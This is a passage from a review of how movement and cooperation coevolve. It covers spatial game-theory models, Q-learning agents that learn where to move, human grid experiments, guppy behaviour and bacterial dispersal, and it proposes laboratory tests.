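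The fee does matter for mobile cooperators. In runs with a density of 0.65 and a multiplication factor of 4, they survived the initial wave of defection better than immobile cooperators did, and both types then spread. As defectors became scarce, the mobile type declined, because the fee for looking out for defectors still reduced its payoff when few were left. When the two types earn the same from the game, a mobile cooperator copies an immobile neighbour with probability 0.69, and the neighbour copies the mobile one with probability 0.31. Lee and colleagues call this the Moor effect, after a character in a play by Schiller who may go once he has done his duty. For much the same reason, Walk Away cooperators lose to cooperators who never leave.

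If immobile cooperators replace the mobile ones and a defector then appears, no cooperator can escape it. These simulations couldn't reveal this potential weakness because they had no mutation.

Mobility helped cooperation most in sparse populations. At a density of 0.25, immobile players froze into separate islands of cooperators and defectors, and about half of them cooperated whatever the multiplication factor. Mobile players connected the islands and raised cooperation considerably, but not to 100%. Small islands of immobile defectors remained because the cooperators elsewhere were satisfied with their neighbours and had no reason to visit the defectors.

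At intermediate densities and low multiplication factors, mobility harmed cooperation. At a density of 0.65, a site next to a player is occupied 65% of the time if the population is immobile. When players can move and the multiplication factor is 3.4, it is occupied about 92% of the time, as inferred from Lee and colleagues' figures. The players had gathered into dense clumps, and the gaps between them broke up the connected network through which cooperation would otherwise have spread. Modest clumping is enough to break up the network because this density is only slightly above the percolation threshold.

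### When it pays to leave a cooperative group

The successful rules described so far keep players near cooperators. Prigent and Mullon found that selection can favour moving away from cooperators when the movement is dispersal. In their model, each adult in a group of N decides whether to contribute to a common good, at a cost C. If k adults contribute, each adult in the group gains B_k/N. The adults then have offspring, and each offspring leaves the group with a probability d_k that depends on k. Each d_k can evolve, as can the probability of contributing. The adults die, and the offspring compete for the N places in each group.

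When nobody else contributes and the effects on births are small, selection favours contributing if

(B₁/N − C) + κ(N − 1)B₁/N + A > 0.

The first term is the contributor's own net gain. The second is the benefit to its groupmates, weighted by κ, which balances their relatedness against the competition among relatives that extra births create. A is how much contributing affects competition by changing how many offspring leave. If dispersal doesn't depend on contributions, κ and A are both zero, and only the contributor's own gain matters, as in Taylor's model. At least one of them can become positive if offspring leave more readily with one contributor than with none. The extra offspring then compete elsewhere, as in Kanwal and Gardner's model.

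In one example, each contribution takes 0.3 from the contributor and produces a benefit of 1, which four adults share equally. The contributor gets back only 0.25, so contributing can't spread if dispersal is unconditional. With conditional dispersal, contributing often spread to the whole population, provided that offspring initially left more readily from groups with one contributor and that the death rate among dispersers was not too low. When few dispersers die, competition at home is weaker, so there is less to gain by relieving it.

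The right kind of dispersal first has to arise by chance. In a population without contributors, the response to contributors has no effect, so selection can't improve it and it drifts. In simulations of 125 groups where 85% of dispersers died, the population switched between full cooperation and none, and spent more time cooperating. When only 5% died, it stayed without cooperation. Prigent and Mullon think a response to crowding is a more likely starting point than chance. Cooperation produces more offspring, which crowds cooperative groups, so individuals that already leave crowded groups will tend to leave cooperative ones without having to count contributors.

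When each additional contributor adds less to the common good than the last, a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors can evolve, and groups then differ in how many contribute. Selection can then shape how an offspring's chance of staying depends on the number of contributors across the whole range. About the same number of offspring end up staying in every group, as they do when dispersal responds to crowding. In Prigent and Mullon's example, a group of four contributors produces 3.1 times as many offspring as a group with none, so if 90% of offspring stayed in the group with none, about 29% would stay in the group of four.

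Under some of these conditions, the population splits into full cooperators and full defectors, whose offspring respond differently to the number of cooperators in their group. Cooperators' offspring leave less often overall, but their tendency to leave rises steeply with the number of cooperators. When there are few, they face little competition from relatives and do well to stay. Defectors' offspring leave more often and respond less. A defector has fewer relatives in a group with more cooperators, so its offspring relieve less competition among relatives by leaving. They resemble the selfish dispersers in models where players can't react to their neighbours. Leaving doesn't take them to cooperative groups in particular, because all dispersers settle in random groups.

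Walk Away and this rule respond to cooperation in opposite ways because helpful partners are scarce in the first case and places in the group are scarce in the second. In the models of Aktipis and of Gibbons and colleagues, players have empty space around them and need partners who help, so they gain by staying with cooperators. In Prigent and Mullon's model, offspring decide whether to leave after help has already increased the number of births. The group has only N places, and the more the adults cooperated, the more relatives compete for them.

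## What changes when players learn where to go?

A player that inherits its movement rule keeps it for life, even if the rule works badly. Better rules spread because their carriers leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Many animals can also change how they move within a lifetime, by repeating moves that were rewarded and dropping those that weren't. When players learn this way, each revises its rule based on its own rewards, and a good rule can be lost when the player that found it dies.

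Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that players who learn can rely on the results of their own actions, whereas players who imitate must know what others do and earn.

Learning and inheritance also differ in what counts as success. Selection can favour a rule that harms the individual if it helps relatives who carry the same rule. This is why many offspring in Kanwal and Gardner's model leave home even when the journey is dangerous. A learner that cared only about its own survival would stay, because leaving is risky and it would face about as much competition elsewhere.

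### How Q-learning works

Most studies of learned movement use Q-learning, a method from computer science. Each player keeps a table with a row for every situation it can tell apart, called a state, and a column for every available action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much the player will earn, now and later, if it takes action a in state s. After each action the player updates that entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

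Here π is the payoff the player has just received, s′ is its new state, and the last term is the highest value in the row for that state. The learning rate α sets how far the latest result replaces the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. The player usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps testing the alternatives.

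Suppose α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, and a defector values moving at 4 and copying its best neighbour at 5. It tries a move at random, lands next to two cooperators and earns 2.8. The value of moving becomes

0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (2.8 + 0.8 × 5) = 6.1,

so the defector will now usually move. If its next move earns nothing, the value falls by 15% to 5.2. A second fruitless move lowers it to 4.4, and the defector goes back to copying.

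### Moving, copying or standing still

In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) used these values of α and γ in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Their players live on a 100 by 100 lattice with four neighbouring sites each. A player's state is only its current strategy, and its reward is its total payoff from its neighbours. Since the state contains nothing about the neighbours, a player can't learn to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, which players evolved to do in the models of Gibbons and colleagues.

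The researchers varied the density and the available actions:

| Available actions | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooperate or defect | More cooperation at lower density, and never zero |
| Cooperate, defect or move | Mobility makes little difference |
| Copy the best neighbour or move | Cooperators disappear under most conditions, but do well near the percolation threshold if moves rarely succeed |
| Copy the best neighbour, move or persist | Cooperators also survive somewhat below the threshold |

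A player that persists keeps its site and strategy. A player that chooses to move goes to a random empty neighbouring site with probability p, which the modellers set for everyone. Players therefore learn whether to try to move, but they can't change p.

With the first set of actions, players on a sparse lattice are often alone and choose at random, so about half of them cooperate. At higher densities, some cooperation remains even when the temptation is high, whereas under the Fermi rule it soon disappears. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to players learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects, but no player can observe what everyone does. The update formula suggests a simpler reason. A defector with only defecting neighbours earns nothing, so the value it gives to defecting falls by 15% each time until cooperating looks better. Such a defector loses nothing by switching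 in the weak form of the game but would lose in the donation form, so cooperation might be rarer there.

Adding movement to this set changed little. At b = 1.4, the share of cooperators stayed within a narrow range, and among the mobile populations it was lowest when moves usually failed or the lattice was nearly full.

Mobility mattered much more when players could copy their best neighbour. Compared with no movement, very little movement raised cooperation near the percolation threshold and lowered it on sparser lattices. In examples at the threshold, defectors quickly took over when every attempt to move to an empty site succeeded, but clusters of cooperators lasted when only 1% of attempts succeeded. Players in these clusters mostly chose to copy, while defectors mostly chose to move and invaded the clusters.

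As in Koella's model, cooperators stay and defectors travel, although players here do not inherit their behaviour. But when moving was the only alternative to copying, a defector could have moved to avoid becoming a cooperator rather than to find new cooperators to exploit. The last set of actions helps to separate these motives, because a defector can also keep its strategy by persisting. Most defectors still chose to move, so travelling itself probably benefits them.

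### How persisting and copying players protect each other

Adding the option to persist let cooperators survive at low mobility just below the percolation threshold, where they had previously died out. Their clusters contained both persisting and copying players. Both types need protection from mobile defectors, and Mangold and colleagues call their relationship a mutualistic symbiosis. Persisting cooperators surround the copying players and shield them from successful defectors, whom the copying players would otherwise copy. In return, persisting players earn more inside a cluster than they would alone or among defectors.

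Exploration may account for part of the improvement. Players in these simulations chose an action at random 15% of the time, so with two possible actions, even a cooperator that had learned never to move would try to move in 7.5% of its turns. With three actions, its rates of random moving and random copying both fall to 5%. Adding a third action therefore makes clusters more stable even before players learn anything about it. Running both versions with the same rates of random moving and copying would show how much the shielding adds.

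The dependence on density and mobility resembles what Vainstein and colleagues found among random walkers with fixed rules, where a little movement helped cooperation and more harmed it. Mangold and colleagues conclude that learned and fixed update rules can give qualitatively equivalent results. But the similarity is partly built in, because copying the best neighbour was one of the two available actions, so players learned when to use the old rule but could not replace it. When they had to learn to cooperate or defect without copying, the results were quite different.

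### Learning to follow a shared resource

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), players learn only where to go. The model has 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to produce a resource that everyone consumes and that spreads slowly between neighbouring patches. On a patch with n players and an amount φ of the resource, a cooperator earns 7φ − 1 − n/20 per unit of time and a defector earns 6φ − n/20, where n/20 is the penalty for crowding. Because φ never exceeds 1, a defector always earns at least as much as a cooperator on the same patch.

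Each player has its own table and chooses between staying, moving left and moving right. A player can tell whether its own patch and the two adjacent ones are rich or crowded, but not who cooperates. After about 80,000 decisions per player, the researchers stopped the learning and measured how the players behaved.

Cooperators learned to follow the resource. When only cooperators learned, those on poor patches with a richer patch next to them moved towards it with probability 0.71 and away from it with probability 0.08. Since cooperators produce the resource, their arrival made rich patches richer and attracted more cooperators, which formed clusters. Zhang and Zhao tested this explanation by summarising the learned behaviour as a simple rule, then making moves towards and away from the richer patch equally likely. The clusters disappeared in all 50 runs.

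In the results below, clustering is the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean, which is about 1 if they are scattered at random:

| Who learns | Clustering | Total payoff | Average cooperator | Average defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all move at random) | 0.9 | 2199 | 3.38 | 3.56 |
| Only defectors | 0.9 | 2205 | 3.36 | 3.65 |
| Only cooperators | 24.7 | 1759 | 3.23 | 1.6 |
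| Both, at the same rate | 7.9 | 1977 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Both, cooperators four times as fast | 14.7 | 1783 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

Whenever cooperators learned where to go, crowding left the population as a whole worse off than if everyone had moved at random. Ten players on each of the 64 patches would lose 320 in total to crowding, but 20 players on each of half the patches would lose 640. Cooperators produce the same amount of resource wherever they are, so gathering can't make up for this loss. When only cooperators learned, the resource level around them rose from 0.70 to 0.85, but they earned less than before.

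Yao and colleagues found that payoff-driven moves can lower a population's average payoff, but they wrote the movement rule themselves. In Zhang and Zhao's model, players learn a harmful rule from their own rewards, which reflect the crowding on their patch but not the crowding they cause for others. When Zhang and Zhao subtracted the harm to others from each player's reward during learning, clustering almost vanished among players learning at equal rates, and the total payoff rose from 1977 to 2203. When only cooperators learned, the same change recovered about 63% of the lost payoff.

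When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters became bands that travelled around the ring. Left and right are equivalent in this model, but most players had come to prefer the same direction. Removing this preference from the learned tables stopped nearly all the bands, although many cooperators still gathered. The bands look much like the travelling groups of Ichinose and colleagues, with defectors concentrated two patches behind the cooperators. But these defectors learned their direction instead of inheriting it.

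Defectors with learned movement rules can reduce or increase clustering among cooperators, depending on whom the cooperators trained with. They reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among cooperators who had trained alongside them, but raised it from 24.7 to 45.6 among those who had trained with random movers. In the second case, the total payoff fell to 883.

### Why this is not full coevolution

In Zhang and Zhao's model, cooperators can't become defectors, and nobody is born or dies. A growing cluster only means that cooperators have gathered in one place, so the model can't show whether cooperation would spread.

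If the payoffs in the table determined reproduction, cooperation would probably increase when only cooperators learn, because they earn about twice as much as defectors. When defectors learn too, they earn more than cooperators and would increase instead. This contrast is close to Perc and Szolnoki's warning about giving cooperators a skill that defectors lack. The payoffs are only a rough guide, because a change in the numbers of each type would also change what everyone learns.

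In *Q-learning-based migration leading to spontaneous emergence of segregation* (He, Geng and colleagues, 2022), players adapt their strategies in response to payoffs and use Q-learning to guide their migration. Cooperation came to dominate in dense populations, and players separated spontaneously in three ways. Mangold and colleagues' copying players cooperated most at intermediate densities, so the effect of density seems to depend on how players change strategy as well as on whether they learn where to move.

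### Learned movement in rock-paper-scissors

In the cyclic model by Jiang and colleagues, which Zhang and Zhao cite, learned movement prevented most extinctions at high mobility. All members of a species use and update the same table. Its states are the numbers of prey and predators on the four neighbouring sites, and its actions are movement rates from about 1/400 to 400 times the baseline. Individuals move at random while the tables develop, then follow the finished tables without further learning.

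With a reward of 2 for killing prey and 0.5 for surviving a round, individuals learned to leave when predators were near and stay when prey were near. The resulting mixture of fast and slow individuals broke up the spirals that normally outgrow the lattice. Raising the reward for killing to 40 made individuals stay too often, so clusters formed again. Raising the reward for survival instead made nearly all individuals move fast. Extinction became more likely in both cases.

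Learning by one species alone can also threaten coexistence. Jiang and colleagues let one species use its learned table while the other two moved at a fixed rate well below the usual extinction threshold. The learners became the most common species, but species went extinct in 15% or 19% of runs (the paper gives both figures). In one such run, the learners' prey died out first. That prey had kept the learners' predators in check, so the predators then multiplied and wiped out the learners.

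In Menezes and colleagues' model, the only species with adaptive movement became rarer instead. Its members could at most double their speed, so they may have been much less able to escape.

### Would selection produce the same rules?

We can expect learning and selection to be somewhat similar because similar equations can describe them. In the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how a continuous approximation of Q-learning gives almost the same equation for the probability that one player chooses each action. An extra term keeps the player trying less successful actions, somewhat as mutation keeps reintroducing unsuccessful types.

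This equation describes competition between one player's actions, so it leaves out any benefit to relatives. It also describes gradual learning without separate states. Mangold and colleagues' players replace three quarters of an old estimate at each update, so the equation may predict their behavior poorly.

When players learn simultaneously, their behaviour may also never stabilise. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best actions assumes an environment that doesn't change, but here each player's environment includes other learners. According to *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024), when players explore little, chaotic behaviour becomes more likely as their number grows. Leonte and colleagues found that having few neighbours helps learning converge, and their simulations converged with as many as 200 players on sparse networks.

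Their condition for guaranteed convergence is much harder to meet. Each player's exploration rate must exceed the largest eigenvalue of the network times a number that depends on the payoffs. For the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.4 on a full lattice, the eigenvalue is 4 and the number is 2.72, so the rate must be above 10.9. At that rate, a player with four cooperating neighbours would defect only 54% of the time, although defecting earns 5.6 and cooperating earns 4. Learning may well converge with less exploration, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't cover players whose movement keeps changing the network.

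Mangold and colleagues acknowledge the problem and check their results partly by their match with earlier fixed-rule results. Zhang and Zhao do not claim convergence, and some of their results changed in longer runs. After 200 rounds of training, the population did better when both types learned at equal rates than when only cooperators learned, but by 1,400 to 1,600 rounds this ranking had reversed. The loss compared with random movement persisted throughout the longer runs.

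The relative speed of learning to move and learning to play probably matters too. Erovenko and Broom found that, among players with inherited traits, outcomes differed depending on whether strategies mutated rarely or as often as the tendency to stay. Mangold and colleagues use one learning rate for all actions, and Zhang and Zhao hold strategies fixed, so neither study tests whether relative speed matters for players who learn. A model with separate learning rates for moving and for changing strategy would test this.

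If movement is learned, selection can still act on what players inherit, such as how fast they learn or what they find rewarding. Jiang and colleagues set the rewards, but one of their experiments suggests which might spread. They gave one species the balanced rewards, a second a strong reward for survival and a third a strong reward for killing. The species rewarded for survival became the most common, and the balanced one did worst. Yet balanced rewards had preserved all three species when everyone shared them. About two thirds of the runs ended in extinction. Because the experiment tested competition between species, it is weak evidence about which rewards would spread within one.

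## Do people and other organisms behave as the models predict?

For movement and cooperation to coevolve, both must be heritable, and a change in either must alter selection on the other. Two weaker findings can be mistaken for coevolution. Movement may affect how much individuals cooperate even if selection does not act on it, and cooperative individuals may move more or less than others for an unrelated reason. Experiments with people can support only these weaker claims, because participants choose their behaviour and have no offspring to inherit it. But the experiments can show whether players leave and stay as the models assume.

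### People who move one site at a time

In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) tested 80 students in four sessions of 20. Each group played on an 8 by 8 grid with joined edges, so the density was 0.31 and each site had eight neighbours. Every group played twice, starting from new random positions. Each game lasted 50 rounds, but participants knew only that it would last between 30 and 60, so they could not plan for the final round.

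In each round, participants first chose to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. They could then move to an empty neighbouring site for free. Finally, each pair of neighbours played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Participants could see their neighbours' latest strategies but not their earnings, and they did not know who else they would meet if they moved.

These payoffs match the donation form with b = 6 and c = 2, plus 2 points for each neighbour. Defecting therefore always earns 2 points more per neighbour. If cooperators and defectors have the same number of neighbours, cooperators earn more only when assortment r is above one third.

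About 40% of participants cooperated at first, but the share soon fell to about 20% and stayed there. Antonioni and colleagues conclude that mobility does not promote cooperation. They did not run a version without movement, relying instead on other researchers' earlier experiments, in which cooperation also settled near 20% on full grids where participants could not choose to move. Those experiments differed in other ways too, so Antonioni and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect of movement.

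Small clusters of cooperators formed in most sessions but broke up within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edge left or began to defect. Players who copied their highest-earning neighbour would have kept cooperating longer. On a full grid with these payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border earns 30 points and the defector facing it earns 34, but the cooperators just behind the border earn 48. The border cooperator would therefore copy them and keep cooperating.

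The participants could not copy the highest earners because they did not see what others earned. Many behaved as "moody conditional cooperators", a pattern researchers had already found on fixed grids. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting they usually defected again.

Movement declined during the experiment, and by the end only 10% to 20% of participants moved in each round. Participants also clustered, and their average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about 4. Among participants with the same number of cooperating neighbours, cooperators moved more often than defectors. Cooperators moved especially often when they had more than four defecting neighbours, while defectors moved more than cooperators when they had few defecting neighbours. Both types moved most when they had about equal numbers of cooperating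 and defecting neighbours.

Antonioni and colleagues attribute the late moves to spite, because a cooperator loses no points by staying next to a defector. But a cooperator that moves may find another cooperator, who is worth 6 points per round, so it also has a selfish reason to move.

One explanation for the low level of cooperation is that people who move away from a defector also leave cooperators behind. Short steps also often leave a player next to the same defector. A player that steps sideways still borders four of the seven other sites it bordered before, and one that steps diagonally still borders two. By contrast, cooperation increased in experiments by Rand and colleagues and by Wang, Suri and Watts, where participants could cut and form links one at a time.

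### People who can leave a whole neighbourhood

In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior* (Efferson, Roca and colleagues, 2016), people could move further. Moving was free, and participants could request any empty site up to four sites away in each direction, far enough to leave every neighbour behind. Each session had 31 or 35 participants on a 12 by 12 grid and lasted 100 periods.

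In each period, participants received an endowment and decided whether to contribute it to a public good. A cooperator with n neighbours, k of whom cooperated, earned 2(k + 1)/(n + 1) endowments, and a defector earned 1 + 2k/(n + 1). Participants with no neighbours kept their endowment.

Cooperating with n neighbours therefore costs (n − 1)/(n + 1) of an endowment, which is zero with one neighbour, a third with two and three-fifths with four. An isolated pair faces no dilemma, and people in small groups give up relatively little by cooperating.

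Participants knew how many neighbours they had and how much they had earned, so they could work out how many neighbours had cooperated. They could see which sites other people occupied but not how those people behaved.

In each period of the control sessions, a computer randomly placed people on the sites that participants in the main sessions had occupied. Both versions therefore had the same pattern of occupied sites, but only participants in the main sessions chose where to go. Each version had two sessions and 66 participants.

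When people chose their locations, about 40% cooperated from roughly period 10 to period 90. Their odds of cooperating were 2.4 times those in the control, which implies a little over 20% cooperation there. In the last 50 periods, average earnings in endowments were:

| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose their location | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| The computer assigned locations | 0.93 | 1.21 |

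Efferson and colleagues traced the difference to assortment. They divided the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors into cooperators' returns from their own contributions, their gain from having more cooperative neighbours than defectors had, and the endowments they gave up. Only the gain from more cooperative neighbours developed differently in the two versions. It grew until cooperating no longer lowered a person's earnings on average. If these payoffs had determined reproduction, selection would have favoured neither type.

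Cooperators and defectors moved about equally often, in 32% and 30% of periods respectively. Cooperators tended to leave neighbourhoods where few people cooperated, while defectors' moves did not depend on how many of their neighbours cooperated. But defectors tended to leave small neighbourhoods, which were slightly more cooperative than large ones, so they may have left cooperators by accident.

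Moving also helped people keep cooperating. Participants who asked to move stated whether they would cooperate if they got the new site and whether they would if someone else got it and they had to stay. Those who had just cooperated chose to cooperate 78% of the time if they could move, but only 48% if they had to stay. Those who had just defected rarely chose to cooperate in either case.

The experiment does not show that moving is better for cooperation than staying put. The control reshuffled everyone in every period, so people could neither stay with good neighbours nor leave bad ones. The control was therefore more like a well-mixed population than a lattice of immobile players. A version with fixed positions would show how much of the benefit came from moving.

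Being able to move farther probably helps explain why participants cooperated more than in the experiment of Antonioni and colleagues. But participants also gave up less by cooperating in small groups, and the experiments differed in what participants knew about their neighbours. Running one of the experiments with both short and long moves would separate the effect of distance from the effects of these other differences.

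### People who change groups

In other experiments, people move between groups instead of sites. *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment* includes an immobile condition, which both grid experiments lack. Its 168 participants either could not move or could move at a high or low cost. Cooperative groups were more likely to grow when moving was easier, but mobility did not change how group size affected cooperation. Movement therefore sped up changes in the groups without making people more cooperative.

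Growth can harm cooperative groups if it brings in defectors. In the public goods experiments of *Mobility and Cooperation*, more cooperative participants kept moving away from less cooperative ones, who tried to join cooperative groups and benefit from their contributions. Similarly, in the models of Ichinose and colleagues and of Joshi and colleagues, cooperators gather and defectors then exploit their groups. Efferson and colleagues' defectors may not have followed cooperators because they could not tell where cooperators were.

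Newcomers may also cooperate less simply because they are new. Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, analysed about 1.5 million decisions by 135,000 players of an online game. Newcomers contributed less than established members but became more like them over time. Changes in group membership were also correlated with lower cooperation, though this could be partly because people leave groups where cooperation is already failing.

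Movement can also affect whom people help. Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025), in *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, divided participants into two groups. Cooperation between the groups declined when people met only members of their own group. It was higher when they had to meet outsiders or could move freely between the groups. Participants could also reward one another's behaviour, so movement was not the only thing that supported cooperation.

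### Which movement rules fit the evidence?

The grid experiments provide little support for a random walk with a fixed probability of moving. People's movements depended on their neighbours, and over time people moved less often in the experiment by Antonioni and colleagues and more often in the one by Efferson and colleagues.

The results of Efferson and colleagues fit Walk Away better. Cooperators and defectors both asked to move more often after low earnings, and Walk Away requires no information beyond earnings. But many cooperators chose to defect when they could not leave, whereas a Walk Away player never changes strategy. Hamilton and Taborsky's model, in which a bad experience can affect both movement and cooperation, is closer to this behaviour.

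Neither grid experiment tests the more demanding rules. Players in Helbing and Yu's model know what they would earn at each empty site, and players in Cardinot and colleagues' model compare their earnings with their neighbours'. Participants in the experiments could do neither. Antonioni and colleagues' participants had enough information to use Follow-Flee, but the published results describe how often they moved, not in which direction.

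Guppies also seem to walk away. These small fish sometimes approach a predator to see how dangerous it is. The whole shoal benefits from the information, but the fish that approach take a risk, which is lower if they go together.

In *Trinidadian guppies use a social heuristic that can support cooperation among non-kin*, Darden, James and colleagues put single female guppies in a tank with a predator at one end and four unfamiliar guppies in a transparent compartment at the other. In some trials, a mirror along the side made it look as if a companion was also approaching the predator. Without the mirror, the fish had to approach alone, as if the others had defected.

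Each fish then chose between two new shoals. One had eaten the same food as the first shoal and so smelled like it, while the other had an unfamiliar smell. Of the 129 fish in the analysis, only those that had experienced defection with a predator present clearly preferred the unfamiliar shoal. Those that had experienced apparent cooperation showed some preference for the familiar smell, but not enough to rule out chance.

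Darden and colleagues also exposed 63 fish to the food smells and a predator without any companions, to test whether the fish were only avoiding a smell that they associated with danger. These fish did not avoid the smell afterwards. The results therefore support leaving defectors, as in Walk Away, more than seeking out cooperators. Darden and colleagues did not test whether guppies inherit this tendency, so the experiment does not show whether selection can change it.

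### When researchers control how bacteria disperse

Bacteria are better suited than people or fish to experiments on evolution because they reproduce quickly and researchers can compare strains with known differences. In many of these experiments, the cooperative trait is releasing siderophores, molecules that collect iron. Making these molecules takes energy, and neighbouring cells can use them without making any.

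In *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) tested how dispersal patterns affect selection for siderophore production in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Limited dispersal did not favour producers, which supports Taylor's prediction that competition among relatives cancels the benefit of keeping them together. Producers did benefit when cells dispersed in groups, because this kept relatives together while reducing competition between them.

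In the model by Ichinose and colleagues, groups evolved to travel together, but Kümmerli and colleagues imposed group dispersal in their experiment. The experiment therefore shows that group dispersal would help cooperators, but not that selection would produce it.

*Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil* (Luján, Gómez and Buckling, 2015) shows that mixing can help cheats, in this case bacteria that do not produce siderophores. When each type grew alone in compost, producers did better than non-producers. Non-producers could invade when rare but could not displace producers. Non-producers did better in a shaken mixture of soil and water, which breaks up the spatial structure. However, shaking spreads the siderophores as well as the cells, so the result does not isolate the effect of cell movement.

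*The social evolution of dispersal with public goods cooperation* (Taylor, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2013) combined experiments on bacteria with a mathematical model to study how cooperation affects selection on dispersal. When patches were sparsely occupied, selection always favoured dispersal. When they were crowded, it favoured more dispersal if cheats were only in the home patch and less if cheats were everywhere, because leaving is more worthwhile when there are fewer cheats elsewhere.

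Together, these experiments provide evidence that dispersal can change selection on cooperation and that the presence of cheats can change selection on dispersal. They do not show how the two traits would evolve if both could change in the same population.

### Do cooperative individuals disperse less?

In several social animals, staying in the group is associated with helping, as many models predict. Hochberg and colleagues describe cichlid fish and meerkats that help less when they are preparing to leave their group. In two species of mole-rat, non-breeding helpers live alongside dispersers that hardly help.

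A meerkat that stops helping before it leaves is one individual changing its behaviour at a new stage of life, so these cases do not show that altruists and egoists inherit different tendencies to move. Hochberg and colleagues suggest that helpers may lose less by stopping at this stage, because the threat of eviction matters less to an animal that is about to leave.

Some cooperative species also disperse widely, and Jacob et al. (2016) cite research on ants, mole-rats and lizards as examples. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cooperation is itself a way of moving, because cells swarm across soft surfaces as a group, using a mechanism that burdens each cell.

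Research on *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled aquatic organism, shows why average dispersal rates can be misleading. Its cells form groups and exchange growth factors that help them survive when cells are scarce. *Cooperative social clusters are not destroyed by dispersal in a ciliate* compared ten genetically distinct strains. The most social strains produced some cells that hardly moved and others specialised for long-distance dispersal, while cells of less social strains mostly travelled short distances.

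Jacob et al. later found that highly social strains of *Tetrahymena* dispersed less as density increased, whereas Kanwal and Gardner's model predicts that dispersal increases with crowding. One possible reason is that *Tetrahymena* groups gain more from living together than they lose to local competition, while the model has a fixed number of breeding places.

Comparing strains provides stronger evidence of an inherited association than comparing animals at different stages of life. But ten strains are a small sample, and they differ in more than sociability and dispersal. For example, selection on growth or cell size could have changed both traits even if neither trait affected selection on the other.

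Assortment in the wild does not clearly show coevolution either. Brask and colleagues found that wild guppies associate with others of similar cooperativeness, a pattern that the Walk Away strategy could produce. Smith and colleagues found similar assortment among hunter-gatherers who often change residence. But people can also become more alike by adjusting to those around them, so assortment need not mean that cooperators moved towards one another.

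### What would a direct test measure?

Several experiments have tested whether movement affects cooperation, but few include an immobile population for comparison. Examples of movement and cooperation occurring together are easy to find, but most do not separate inherited differences from changes in behaviour. None of the experiments described here both let the two traits evolve and measured how each affected selection on the other.

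Bacteria would be a good choice for such an experiment. Researchers could start many populations with the same mixture of siderophore producers and non-producers, each including strains that disperse more and strains that disperse less. They could then compare four versions:

| What can evolve | What the version measures |
|---|---|
| Both traits | How the traits change together |
| Dispersal only, with cooperation held fixed | How different levels of cooperation affect dispersal |
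| Cooperation only, with dispersal held fixed | How different rates of dispersal affect cooperation |
| Neither trait | How density and chance events change the populations |

The researchers would need to measure both traits in individual lineages over time, because population averages could hide a split into cooperative stayers and selfish dispersers. They would also need to record population density, because cooperation could increase movement through crowding, as in the model of Le Galliard and colleagues. Comparing populations with and without empty patches would test for this effect.

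Changes in both movement and cooperation would not prove coevolution, because each trait could be adapting separately to laboratory conditions. To test whether the traits influence each other, the researchers could freeze samples at intervals and have the strains compete under earlier and later conditions. If a mobile strain does better against the original mixture of cooperators than against the evolved one, the change in cooperation has altered selection on movement. To test for the opposite effect, they would also need to compare how well cooperators do at the original and evolved rates of dispersal.

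To study conditional movement, researchers would have to measure how readily each lineage leaves cooperators and how readily it leaves defectors, rather than a single dispersal rate. Guppies might be suitable, though they are much slower to study than bacteria. Dimitriadou, Croft and Darden have already bred guppies for high and low leadership in a cooperative setting. Testing whether these lines also differ in how they respond to defection would show whether selection on cooperation can change a rule for leaving.
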